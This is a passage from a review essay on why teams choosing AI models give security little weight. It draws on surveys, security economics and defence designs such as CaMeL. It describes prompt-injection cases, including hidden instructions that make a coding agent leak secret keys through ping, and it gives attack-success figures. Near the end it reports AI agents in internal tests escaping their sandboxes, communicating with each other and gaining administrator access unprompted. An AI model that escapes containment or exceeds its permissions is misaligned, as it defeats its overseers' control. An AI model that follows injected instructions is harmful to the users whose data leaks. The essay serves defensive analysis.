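| External tools and packages | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Models and data account for 16% of the problems and less than 6% of the solutions. The researchers define security broadly enough to include accidental crashes, and 325 of the software problems were incompatible files, frameworks or packages. Without those, models and data would still make up only a fifth of the total. Some concerns about models are also counted as software problems. The software row includes 85 reports of unsafe file loading, in which Python's pickle format is a recurring complaint, and many of these reports concern file security, one of the four kinds of security.

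The counts don't show whether developers overlook weaknesses in models or simply run into them less often. The shortage of fixes may be another explanation. A developer who finds an outdated package can propose an upgrade, but one who finds that a model obeys hidden instructions can propose little beyond rewording the prompt or filtering the output, and may not bother to start a discussion. The study covers only open-source projects, so it excludes private discussions within companies.

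### Comfort from a "Safe" label

People do respond to a simple security signal when one exists. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 62 people without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 53 who had loaded or shared models, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face.

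The 53 also rated short programs that load a model with Keras, a library for building models. Average comfort was 4.5 out of 10 when the program turned off a setting called "safe mode" and 7.8 when it turned the setting on. The number who worried about hostile code fell from 44 to eight. Those eight included four of the sample's nine cybersecurity specialists and four of the 44 non-specialists. A similar setting in another library, PyTorch, raised comfort only from 5.9 to 7.0. The researchers suggest this may be partly because its name, "weights only", is less reassuring. The setting also requires users to supply some of the model's code separately, which they may see as a risk.

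The specialists had good reason to worry. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws, three in Keras and three in Skops, a library that Hugging Face promotes as a secure way to store models. Each flaw let an attacker run code on the machine of a person who loaded a model, and the three in Keras worked even with safe mode on. Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded a working exploit for each one with Hugging Face's permission. Hugging Face labelled three of the exploits "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth never got a label because one of the scanners stalled. Both exploits labelled "Safe" used the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. The scanners also flagged some harmless Keras models as unsafe.

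Some greater comfort is reasonable, because a hub that catches three out of six exploits protects its users better than one that checks nothing, and the maintainers of Keras and Skops have since fixed all six flaws. But users may take "Safe" to mean that a scanner found the file harmless, when it can also mean that no scanner could interpret the file. Google's security team told the researchers, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code."

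Popularity may give people the same false comfort. Most of the engineers in the 2023 interviews relied on a hub's reputation or a model's download count. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) argues that either can lead users to overlook warnings or turn off protections for convenience.

This evidence partly supports the view, since people evidently want a security signal and use one when a hub shows it to them. But a bad signal can do harm if people see "Safe" on a file that no scanner could interpret and skip precautions they would otherwise have taken.

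### Buyers who cannot check their suppliers

Security specialists have trouble comparing models too. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a one-day discussion held in September 2025 among 10 practitioners from eight companies active in software security. Participants found it hard to choose third-party models they could trust. Their teams often fell back on company agreements and internal checks, and decisions also depended on where the data would be stored, whether the provider met the relevant rules and whether the lawyers approved. The group was small, but a lack of training is unlikely to explain its members' difficulty, so there is probably a real shortage of usable measures.

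Most of what they relied on instead concerns the provider's security. A contract can require a provider to delete documents after 30 days, but it can't make a model ignore instructions in an email. It could in principle make the provider pay for the consequences.

The participants described a different routine for ordinary software components, in which developers make most of the choices and the security team steps in when a scanning tool reports a concern. With a hosted model, the customer has no file to scan, so the security team may never get the alert that would normally bring it in. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports a related problem from a parallel meeting for people from government in July 2025. Participants noted that makers do not publish their models' training data, and they were unsure how to work around this.

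Companies that build products on models they buy have to answer to their own customers for security. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, recruited through the researchers' own networks. One participant said their company could not assure clients that its AI systems were secure, because it could not be sure of its vendors' security. Even after visiting a vendor's data centre, the participant said, the company would still be relying on trust.

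Only one participant put it that strongly, but the underlying complaint was common. Ten of the 15 said they had to trust third parties' compliance blindly, 11 described a lack of standards specific to AI, and eight described a lack of tools for assessing AI systems. Two doubted that ISO 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, was sufficient for AI. One objection to certification was that an audit covers a single moment, while an AI system and the threats to it keep changing. Some participants also pointed out that companies pay the auditors who certify them.

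These interviews covered trustworthy AI in general, including bias and energy use, so "compliance" often meant more than security. The 15 participants included people in marketing and customer support as well as cybersecurity. Three of them thought existing security measures were enough for at least part of their AI systems.

### Whether knowledge would change the choice

If a lack of knowledge and measures is the main cause, supplying them should change which models teams pick. None of these studies tested this. The researchers asked small groups, mostly volunteers or their own contacts, what they knew, feared or found difficult. Those answers do not show which models people would choose.

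A classroom experiment comes closest to testing this view, though it concerned code rather than the choice of a model. *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports on 61 undergraduates in a security class, 51 of whom had already completed security coursework. The students got two programming tasks, one on encryption and one on running system commands, and a coding assistant that the researchers had secretly altered to suggest code that worked but was insecure. Neither task mentioned security. Beforehand, 31 students had said they distrusted the security of AI-written code, and only 11 had said they trusted it. Over 95% of the students still accepted the insecure suggestion.

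These students probably knew more about security than many people who choose models, but that knowledge made almost no difference when the task asked only for working code. A manager who asks for an accurate, fast and cheap model puts a developer in much the same position. The comparison is limited, however, because students have little at stake in an exercise, and distrusting AI-written code in general doesn't mean knowing that a particular encryption mode is weak. Park and colleagues also did not test a group whose tasks mentioned security, so the experiment can't show how much a simple reminder would have helped.

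The four kinds of security differ in how easy they are to check, which gives another way to test the view. Resistance to manipulation takes skill and time to measure, and published figures are seldom comparable, so missing measures could well explain why a team ignores it. A file's format and a provider's terms for keeping data are usually public, and a team can look up both in minutes. If a team skips even those checks, a lack of measures is a poor explanation, but a lack of training or interest could still be the reason.

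Training and interest are hard to separate, because people tend to learn what somebody requires of them. The participants in Mink and colleagues' study kept up with what their projects, compliance courses and degrees required, which almost never included attacks on models, and their clients and managers rarely asked about such attacks. When clients did ask for something, people learned it. One participant, for example, had taken security and privacy courses because the certificates helped to win over big clients.

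## The view that those who choose gain little from security

People who learn about security only when a client asks for it may be responding sensibly to their incentives. On this view, even a team with accurate security scores would often pick a less secure model, because the team pays for the extra security while other people get much of the benefit. This argument comes from the economics of information security. The field's founding papers discuss used cars, cash machines and company databases, so each step of the argument needs checking against how teams buy AI models.

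### Why makers may earn little from a secure model

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) described a used-car market in which owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only the cars that are worth *p* or less to them, and the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value that average at 0.75*p*, which is less than the price, so nobody buys. At a price above 2, owners offer every car, but the average car is then worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

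Suppose hardening a model against manipulation costs its maker $20,000 a year per customer and is worth $30,000 to the customer. Customers can't tell which models are hardened and guess that half of them are, so they will pay at most $15,000 extra for any model. A maker who hardens its model therefore loses $5,000 per customer. Makers stop hardening their models, and customers eventually notice and stop paying extra.

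*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) applies Akerlof's reasoning to software, where buyers have no reason to pay more for protection they cannot verify. *Security Economics Knowledge Guide* (Moore, 2024) adds that buyers turn to qualities they can judge, such as price and user interface, and that developers put their effort there. For AI models, those qualities are benchmark scores, speed and price per token.

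The comparison with used cars is loose, though. Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, while Anderson and Moore point out that software vendors often do not know how secure their own products are. Hardening a model is also largely a one-off cost, so a maker with many customers needs only a small premium from each. Akerlof also lists institutions that keep such markets going, including guarantees, licensing and brand names. Customers can retaliate against a brand that disappoints them by no longer buying it, so a maker that sells to the same companies every month has more to lose from a bad reputation than a stranger selling one car.

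Independent evaluation is the usual proposal for this problem, but its reliability depends on who pays the evaluator. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares two government schemes for certifying product security. Under the American "Orange Book", the government tested products it would rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory and could choose the one that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over Common Criteria evaluations and found the scheme's handling of all of them unsatisfactory. A company that tests its own AI model has even more control over the result than a vendor that chooses its laboratory.

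### Who bears the loss

Buyers who could judge a product's security perfectly might still not pay for it. Anderson's main example is cash-machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The European banks became careless and had widespread fraud, while the American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Anderson concludes that problems are likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

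A comparison between countries can't isolate the effect of liability, since American banks may have differed in other ways. But Moore notes that the cash machines were much the same everywhere, which makes the difference in liability a plausible cause.

Anderson and Moore note that the hospital directors and insurers who buy medical records systems care about managing accounts and controlling costs, while the patients, whose privacy is at stake, have no part in the purchase. Similarly, a company that puts an AI model into a customer support tool chooses the model, but its customers' records leak if someone manipulates the tool. In 2017, Equifax, an American credit bureau, lost control of the credit reports of 143 million people. According to Moore, much of the harm fell on those people, on other financial institutions at risk of fraud, and on the US government, because the breach exposed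 the finances of some staff with security clearances.

Suppose model B costs a firm $100,000 a year more than model A and is otherwise just as good. The yearly chance of a $10 million loss is 4% with A and 2% with B. B therefore cuts the expected loss from $400,000 to $200,000 a year, which saves twice its extra cost. But if the firm bears only 30% of the loss and its customers bear the rest, B saves the firm just $60,000 a year. The firm is then $40,000 a year better off choosing A, even though that choice leaves the firm and its customers together $100,000 a year worse off.

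The firm would switch if it bore more than half the loss, or if B's extra cost fell below $60,000. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) describes the general pattern as rational underinvestment in security.

The incentive is stronger when the firm itself suffers the loss. If a coding agent deletes the firm's own database, the firm bears nearly all of the loss and should prefer B. But a small company cannot lose more than it owns. A start-up with $1 million in assets bears at most a tenth of a $10 million loss, however the law divides it, though the founders may care a great deal about losing that $1 million.

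A firm may also expect the model's developer to take the blame for security flaws. One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said the consensus holds model developers primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities, but called this unrealistic because it is hard to hold even ordinary software vendors responsible for their flaws. If that is right, a firm that leaves security to the developer still shares the losses with its customers.

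### How much security is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. In their model, an attack comes with probability *t* and succeeds with probability *v*, the vulnerability. A successful attack costs the firm λ. They write *L* for *t*λ, so the expected loss without new spending is *vL*. Spending *z* dollars lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm's net gain is

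[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

and the gain is largest when one more dollar of spending would reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb solved this for two families of functions, *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β measure how well the spending works. For both, the best amount to spend is always below 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss.

One of their examples happens to match the choice between A and B. In the first family, with β = 1, α = 0.00001, *v* = 1 and *L* = $400,000, the best amount to spend is $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. Spending that amount halves the expected loss to $200,000.

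If the firm bears only 30% of the loss, *L*, which in the model means the firm's own loss, drops to $120,000, and the best amount to spend becomes (√1.2 − 1)/0.00001, or about $9,500. Shifting 70% of the loss to other people cuts spending by about 90%. The remaining spending reduces the expected loss to everyone only from $400,000 to about $365,000. If the firm's share is a quarter or less, it spends nothing. A moderate gap between the firm's loss and everyone's loss can have a large effect on security, at least for this family of functions.

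In the second family, by contrast, very vulnerable information can be so expensive to protect that it isn't worth trying. With α = 0.00001 and *L* = $400,000, spending on security is worthwhile only when the vulnerability is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Suppose a persistent attacker can eventually break every model on a shortlist. Paying more for the one that takes slightly longer to break may then bring very little benefit, and a team that ignores the difference is spending sensibly.

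The 1/*e* limit is not a budget for choosing models, because it depends on assumptions that model selection often breaks:

- The firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes. A firm that fears ruin should spend more, and Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses altogether.
- The firm makes a single decision about one threat in one period. A model can face hostile files and prompt injection at once, and attackers change their methods when a defence works.
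- Spending can rise in tiny steps, the first dollar already helps, and there are no new fixed costs. A team that chooses between A and B cannot buy a tenth of B, and it may have to rewrite and retest its prompts before B is any use.

An all-or-nothing choice can justify spending far more than 37% of the expected loss. If another model eliminated the $400,000 expected loss for $300,000 a year, a firm that bore the whole loss would gain by paying for it, even though the price is 75% of the expected loss.

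Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every function that meets their conditions, and Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) showed that it does not. Willemson took functions for threats that a firm can remove entirely at a known cost and adjusted them to meet the original conditions. The best amount to spend could then approach 50% of the expected loss, or 100% if a technical smoothness condition was relaxed slightly. Moore still reports 37% as the field's rule of thumb, but warns that Gordon and Loeb chose their functions for mathematical convenience and that the model cannot set a particular company's budget.

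### Customers who do not ask

Interviews with software practitioners suggest that customers often don't demand security from a firm, though they have a reason to if they bear most of the loss. For *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people at 15 companies about features such as logins, access control and encryption. The researchers counted 22 participants as agreeing that security features are important but less important than functionality, and four as disagreeing. One developer, who worked on real-estate software, gave the order as "functionality, performance, security."

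Seven participants said that customers saw no business value in security features. Six often discussed the potential cost of an exploited flaw with customers, who rarely took the risk seriously. In 19 interviews, participants said that projects usually lacked security requirements at the start. One customer "wanted security" for a medical device that neither stored data nor communicated over a network, but could not say what attack the device should withstand. Only participants in regulated fields such as banking and cars reported starting with a clear list of requirements.

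Hermann and colleagues studied software in general and did not ask how anyone picks an AI model. They also recruited participants partly through their own contacts. The result is still relevant to model selection because the same developers and customers now build products around models. There is little reason to expect customers who don't ask about access control to ask which model resists prompt injection.

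But it only partly fits the economic argument. A customer who would suffer from a breach and still ignores the risk is not passing the harm to anyone else. They have probably misjudged the risk or cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, so better information might help. The economic argument better fits the supplier, who leaves security out because customers won't pay for it.

Suppliers did respond when customers asked. Eighteen participants, against three, said that customers were a main influence on which security features got priority once the essential ones were in place. Twenty relied on the secure defaults of frameworks and cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. One of the twenty admitted not knowing what went on inside them and hoping that the provider followed good practice. A team that gets its model from the same cloud provider may well hope the same about the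 model.

### Choosers and security teams

Teams within a firm can have different incentives. Suppose the firm bears 60% of the $10 million loss, so that B saves it $120,000 a year for an extra $100,000 and is the better choice for the firm. If the extra cost comes out of the product team's budget, but the security team would face the work and blame after a breach, the product team still has reason to pick A, which is worse for both the firm and its customers. Gordon and Loeb note that their model leaves out such conflicts between senior management and the chief information security officer.

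Timing makes the conflict worse. At a 4% yearly risk, a manager who stays for three years has an 88% chance of seeing no breach, compared with 94% under B. The manager's record will probably look the same either way, but a missed launch date or a product that works badly shows up within weeks.

Anderson also mentions that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from well-known suppliers, because this reduces their risk of being fired if something goes wrong. Companies may pay extra for models from famous makers partly for the same reason. In the spending data, this would look like a preference for security, even though the managers were protecting their jobs.

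There is plenty of evidence from 2025 and 2026 on who approves AI, but most of it is too general to show who approves a model. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy BCG, most chief executives said they were the main decision-makers on AI. An undated survey by the analyst firm Futurum Group attributes 76.7% of AI decisions to top executives, including 22.8% to chief executives and 21.7% to chief technology officers. Heads of business units account for 6.6%. These answers probably describe decisions about strategy and large budgets. A chief executive who approves a support chatbot is unlikely to compare the models that could run it.

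Executives and boards also disagree about how much ownership matters. In a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer, 45% of board members, but only 22% of executives, put clear executive ownership and decision rights among the top three factors in being ready to deploy AI (Fortune, 2026). Peter Thies, a co-author of the survey report, explained that executives worry less about who owns AI because many people in a company have something to do with it. That may be how companies work, but it doesn't settle who has to stop a bad choice.

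At some companies surveyed by ISG (2026), a research and advisory firm, security teams define and enforce the rules for using AI, while at others they advise without direct authority to decide. Of the respondents, 27% said their current controls did not explicitly account for AI systems, and another 58% said the controls covered them partly, with known gaps. An older survey, ISACA's *Nearly Half of Companies Exclude Cybersecurity Teams* (2024), found that 45% of security professionals had no involvement in developing, onboarding or implementing AI. Companies have added AI quickly since then, so that figure may no longer hold.

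The people who would handle a security incident are often unprepared for it. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, 56% of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly.

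People who choose models may also assume that someone else has already checked them. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), an interview study of product managers, found that some took no action on responsible AI because they believed other teams were dealing with it. This was more common in larger, more specialised organisations. One said they were "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". In Ireland and the UK, McCormack and colleagues found that staff in areas such as marketing and business development saw accountability as a matter for outside providers or the compliance department. Both studies cover responsible or trustworthy AI broadly, of which security is one part. This kind of assumption differs from a conflict of interest, because a product manager who wrongly believes that the security team has approved a model might choose another one on learning that it hasn't.

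There is little direct evidence that companies reward product teams for delivery and ignore security when they choose a model. The claim is plausible, and it fits with what data scientists told Mink and colleagues, that deadlines and budgets compete with defences. To establish it, a researcher would need to follow actual choices inside companies and record who proposed each model, who could veto it, and whose budget and performance review suffered after an incident.

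### How losses return to the chooser

Critics of this view can accept the arithmetic but question whether a firm bears only 30% of the loss. Damage to its reputation is the most obvious way it could bear more. In the example, the firm bears $3 million of the $10 million loss. If the breach also cost it $2 million in lost business, its total loss would reach $5 million, the point at which it would be indifferent between A and B.

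Moore reports on 16 studies of what happens to share prices after companies announce breaches. All but one found a modest fall. Even a small percentage can be a large sum, since a 0.2% fall wipes $2 million off a company worth $1 billion, although people often take the modest falls as a sign that reputation does little to discipline companies. Part of any fall reflects fines and repair costs that the 30% may already include, so the true addition is smaller. The studies also cover companies with traded shares, and most teams that choose models work elsewhere. Even in a listed company, shareholders' losses affect a product manager only if somebody in the company passes them on.

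Contracts can also shift losses back to those who choose a model, or prevent the losses. One participant in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) said that the company's legal team blocked certain AI tools unless the supplier signed an agreement on where data went, how long it was stored and whether it would be used for training. Such vetoes from outside the product team are probably common in larger companies, but this one covers only provider security.

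Large buyers have the best reason to press for more security. The firm's customers bear $7 million of the possible loss, so B would save them a total of $140,000 a year, more than its extra cost of $100,000. If they are a thousand small customers with equal shares, each gains $140 and none will bother to negotiate. If one large customer bears half of the $7 million, it gains $70,000. Together with the firm's own $60,000 saving, this covers the extra cost, and the two can agree to use B and split the bill. Hermann and colleagues found that explicit requests from customers raise a feature's priority, which suggests that suppliers would listen.

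Such a deal requires the customer to know which model the product uses and how much safer B is. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a Bank of Canada paper, models firms whose clients cannot see how much the firms spend on security. The firms can try to attract clients by signaling their spending, but they still invest too little. In the paper's model, a required minimum or a rule that shifts losses from clients to firms corrects the shortfall.

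If incentives are the main cause, the same company should weigh security more heavily when a failure would expose its own source code than when it would expose its customers' records. That difference would help to distinguish the economic view from a simple lack of knowledge, because a team that cannot compare models on security would give it equally little weight in both cases.

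## The view that security belongs in the system and not in the choice of model

A company might give security scores little weight even if it had reliable scores for every model and would bear the whole loss from a breach. Its engineers could reason that any model on the shortlist will eventually follow a malicious instruction, so they should spend their money on limiting what a manipulated model can do. If those limits hold, the company can reasonably choose the most capable model it can afford. This argument mainly concerns resistance to manipulation, and many security specialists accept at least the premise that any model will eventually be manipulated.

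### Why specialists expect every model to fail

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre clearly set out this view in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, the flaw that let a stranger read other customers' orders through a search box. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by fixing the form of the database command before adding the customer's text, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection because they can't reliably separate instructions from data.

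David C thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. He advises them to use ordinary, non-AI safeguards to limit what the system can do, and to consider not using a language model if the remaining risk is intolerable.

Test results collected by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* support the pessimism. (The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a security firm that builds its tools on the kind of protection they favour.) Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, show an adaptive attacker succeeding 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, an attacker making a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some test scenarios evidently held up much better than others. Few companies would accept a 63%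 chance that someone who can send a hundred emails will get their invoices. Another team attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally shown attack success near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

OWASP's *2. Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit software security foundation, likewise concludes that developers cannot solve prompt injection at the model layer alone. The foundation's 2026 list of the main risks in language-model applications again ranks prompt injection first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that recorded incidents are relatively few. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom to act than is safe, ranks third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

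*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, the security firm Gray Swan AI and several universities, takes this view furthest. It argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, without assuming it will behave. The case for the system's security should then hold whichever model runs inside it, so in theory teams need not consider resistance to manipulation when choosing a model. The paper adds that a robust model can reduce the burden on the other defences.

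### What the limits do

OWASP's "Rule of Two" shows how a team might apply this view. In any one session, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate with the outside. The assistant that reads incoming email and can forward invoices does all three. If the company stops it from sending email, a hidden request for the last ten invoices produces at worst a bad draft. The company could instead let it read only messages from colleagues, so that a stranger's email never reaches it. When a job requires all three, OWASP wants a person to supervise the agent.

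The same guidance describes seven layers of protection and a flaw in each. The first is the model's training, and the second is filters on its input and output. The other five limit the damage after an attack gets through: human approval, automatic monitoring, and three increasingly narrow ways of granting permissions. An email summariser with all its user's permissions can read, send and delete messages, but if it has only the permissions its task requires, it can only read them. In the narrowest arrangement, one component fetches the messages and another summarises them without access to the mail server. However, people tire of approving harmless actions, and designers cannot always predict which permissions a task will need.

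Such limits could justify giving little weight to the model's own security. Suppose an attacker sends 100 emails, each with an independent 5% chance of fooling one model and a 1% chance of fooling another. The chance that at least one email works is 99% against the first model and 63% against the second. If a successful attack costs $500,000, the more resistant model saves about $180,000 in expected loss. If limits reduce the cost of a successful attack to $5,000, the saving drops to about $1,800, and a slight advantage in quality or price outweighs it. The view can therefore be right even when some models are more secure than others, as long as the limits work.

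Small gaps can defeat system-level defences. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer responds. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and ping an address containing them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses this and ten other real attacks on agents. In all eleven, the system failed to control where information could flow.

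The product around a model can also matter as much for security as the model itself. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) examined seven development tools and found wide differences in built-in protections, such as asking the user before acting and isolating the commands the tool runs. A team that compared only models would miss those differences.

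### CaMeL: planning before reading

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs between the models and the tools. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the latest invoice from the printing firm and send the total to Priya in accounts.

1. The planning model sees the user's request and no emails. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the total, send the total to Priya.
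2. The interpreter runs the program line by line.
3. When a line requires somebody to read the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to the second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as "$940".
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may see it. Before any tool acts, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. A policy could, for example, require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to an address that came out of an email.

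If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward ten other invoices, only the reading model sees it. That model cannot forward anything, and the plan has no forwarding step. But a hidden sentence might still make the reading model return $9,400 instead of $940, and the assistant would then send Priya the wrong total.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and office work with attacks planted in the data, against 84% for an unprotected agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL aims to stop succeeded. A team that adopts CaMeL therefore gives up about one in twelve of the tasks its agent would otherwise complete. Its token bill also nearly triples, because CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many tokens. Functionality and cost, which tend to outweigh security when teams choose a model, also count against adopting CaMeL.

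Results on newer benchmarks are much worse. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests defences on open-ended tasks, some of which require the agent to follow helpful instructions it finds along the way. Nearly all the defences with near-perfect results on earlier benchmarks struggled. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed no *AgentDyn* tasks with any model, so it means little that no attack succeeded. *AutoDojo* leaves CaMeL out of its own tests on *AgentDyn* because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. A company would have to write such policies for its own tools and keep them up to date.

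*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to anticipate every cookie banner and login page. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four on AgentDojo. Of the 109 script-checkable tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without the design, the agent completed 31 on the first attempt with it. The paper's headline figure of 57% counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded, and a real user would need a way to tell which attempt had succeeded.

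The same experiments offer some support for choosing models on capability. The choice of screen-reading model made little difference, as three quite different models each completed between 65% and 68% of 60 tasks within five attempts. The choice of planner mattered more. On a smaller set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12 as planner, and the next best model, Grok-4, completed 10.

The reading model still affects security. Foerster and colleagues built an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner. The reading model mistook it for a real one, and the plan's step for dismissing cookie banners then sent the agent to the attacker's website. Two extra checks, one using a second model, did not reliably stop such attacks.

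Other designs keep an ordinary agent and check each action against a set of rules. Narisetty and colleagues tested one, Progent, with a small open-weight model on eight tasks from each of three groups. Average attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around Progent did no better. The share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to the model. The model was weak and the researchers tried only one tailored attack, so Progent might do better with a stronger model or worse against a more inventive attacker.

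Agents that retain information between requests pose another difficulty, because text stored today can influence what an agent does next week. *SPA* (2026) extends the plan-first approach to these agents by keeping security labels attached to whatever they store. It too finds that strong enforcement makes agents somewhat less useful.

### How much access attackers have

A team may also have good reason to give security little weight if attackers cannot reach its model. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023, revised 2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six kinds of attack that researchers study most, including tampering with training data, fooling a model with altered inputs, and copying a model by querying it.

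Researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than practitioners gave outsiders. Of 16 papers on poisoning (corrupting training data to make a model worse), 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the data, but 72% of practitioners said that outsiders had no access to their training data. In eight of 11 papers on fooling a model from outside, the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 5% of practitioners set a limit in that range, while most allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. Only 4% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which the most powerful version of this attack requires.

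Grosse and colleagues found that each of the six attacks was possible against some of the systems, and that 16% of practitioners set no limit on queries. Nearly half also adapted third-party models, which gives an attacker a way in through the original model without touching the company's data. Practitioners who knew more about AI security did not report tighter access, so access may have depended more on what the product was for than on any deliberate plan to protect it.

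The survey is a poor guide to present risks, though. None of the six attacks is prompt injection. The researchers also did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the survey excludes many of the teams that now choose between hosted models.

Agents have since given outsiders a way to reach a model without querying it directly. A company could truthfully say that outsiders can't query its email assistant, even though anyone who knows an employee's address can send it text. Agents that read web pages, support tickets or shared documents are exposed in the same way. An attacker doesn't need to see the model's answer if the agent can act on the attacker's instructions. Yaron's survey found that by 2026 most people who used agents had agents that could change data. The 2023 figures remain useful for models that process only a company's own records,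 where the case for giving security little weight is strongest.

### The controls companies have

If companies put security into the system, we would expect their security staff to be building limits around models. *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) summarises a survey of more than 300 security professionals that Zeltser and Sounil Yu published in September 2026. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Features that AI and cloud providers build into their products came second, controls that companies had built themselves came third, and products made specifically for AI security came last.

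This fits the view in one respect, since most of that protection sits around the model. Existing tools may also provide much of the protection. For example, a company that already restricts which accounts can open its payroll database can apply the same restriction to an agent. But the components that make agents work were the least likely to have their own controls. These are the layer that connects a model to its tools, the data that flows through an agent, and the credentials it uses. If a stranger's message prompts an agent to send an attachment, an email filter may detect only an ordinary attachment from an authorised account. Respondents seem aware of the gap, because they most often named the data and the credentials as their main worries.

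Responsibility for these decisions was also unclear. The chief information security officer or central security leadership was primarily accountable at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents reported shared accountability with no main owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not decided who was accountable. Respondents in that last group, which was small, were about twice as likely as those whose security chief was accountable to report no dedicated control for any part of their AI systems.

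Many companies may not know what they would have to limit in their AI agents. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* cites a survey in which only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into their agents' permissions, use of tools or access to data. A product team that picks the most capable model and assumes somebody else will contain it may be relying on controls that don't exist.

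### Where the limits run out

Even well-built limits cover only part of a model's security. A sandbox can stop a coding agent from deleting files or sending out passwords, but it does not fix flaws in the code the agent writes. If the agent builds an order page that exposes other customers' records, the sandbox will not protect those records once the company publishes the page. Reviews and code scanners can catch some of these flaws. Yet in Zeltser's survey, AI-generated code was the most widespread kind of AI asset, and fewer than half of the organisations that had it used a dedicated control for it. Almost nobody named it as their main worry. Respondents may trust their existing code checks, or they may not have thought about the risk.

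Checks on an agent's actions also come too late to stop hostile code in a model file, and they don't prevent false text. A poisoned document can make a model write a misleading summary without taking any forbidden action, and a person who reads the summary may then make the wrong payment.

The limits themselves can fail against a capable model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes and restricted their network access, but they all shared a service for downloading software packages. The agents used it to communicate with each other and reach the wider internet. They also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers, all without direction from an outside attacker.

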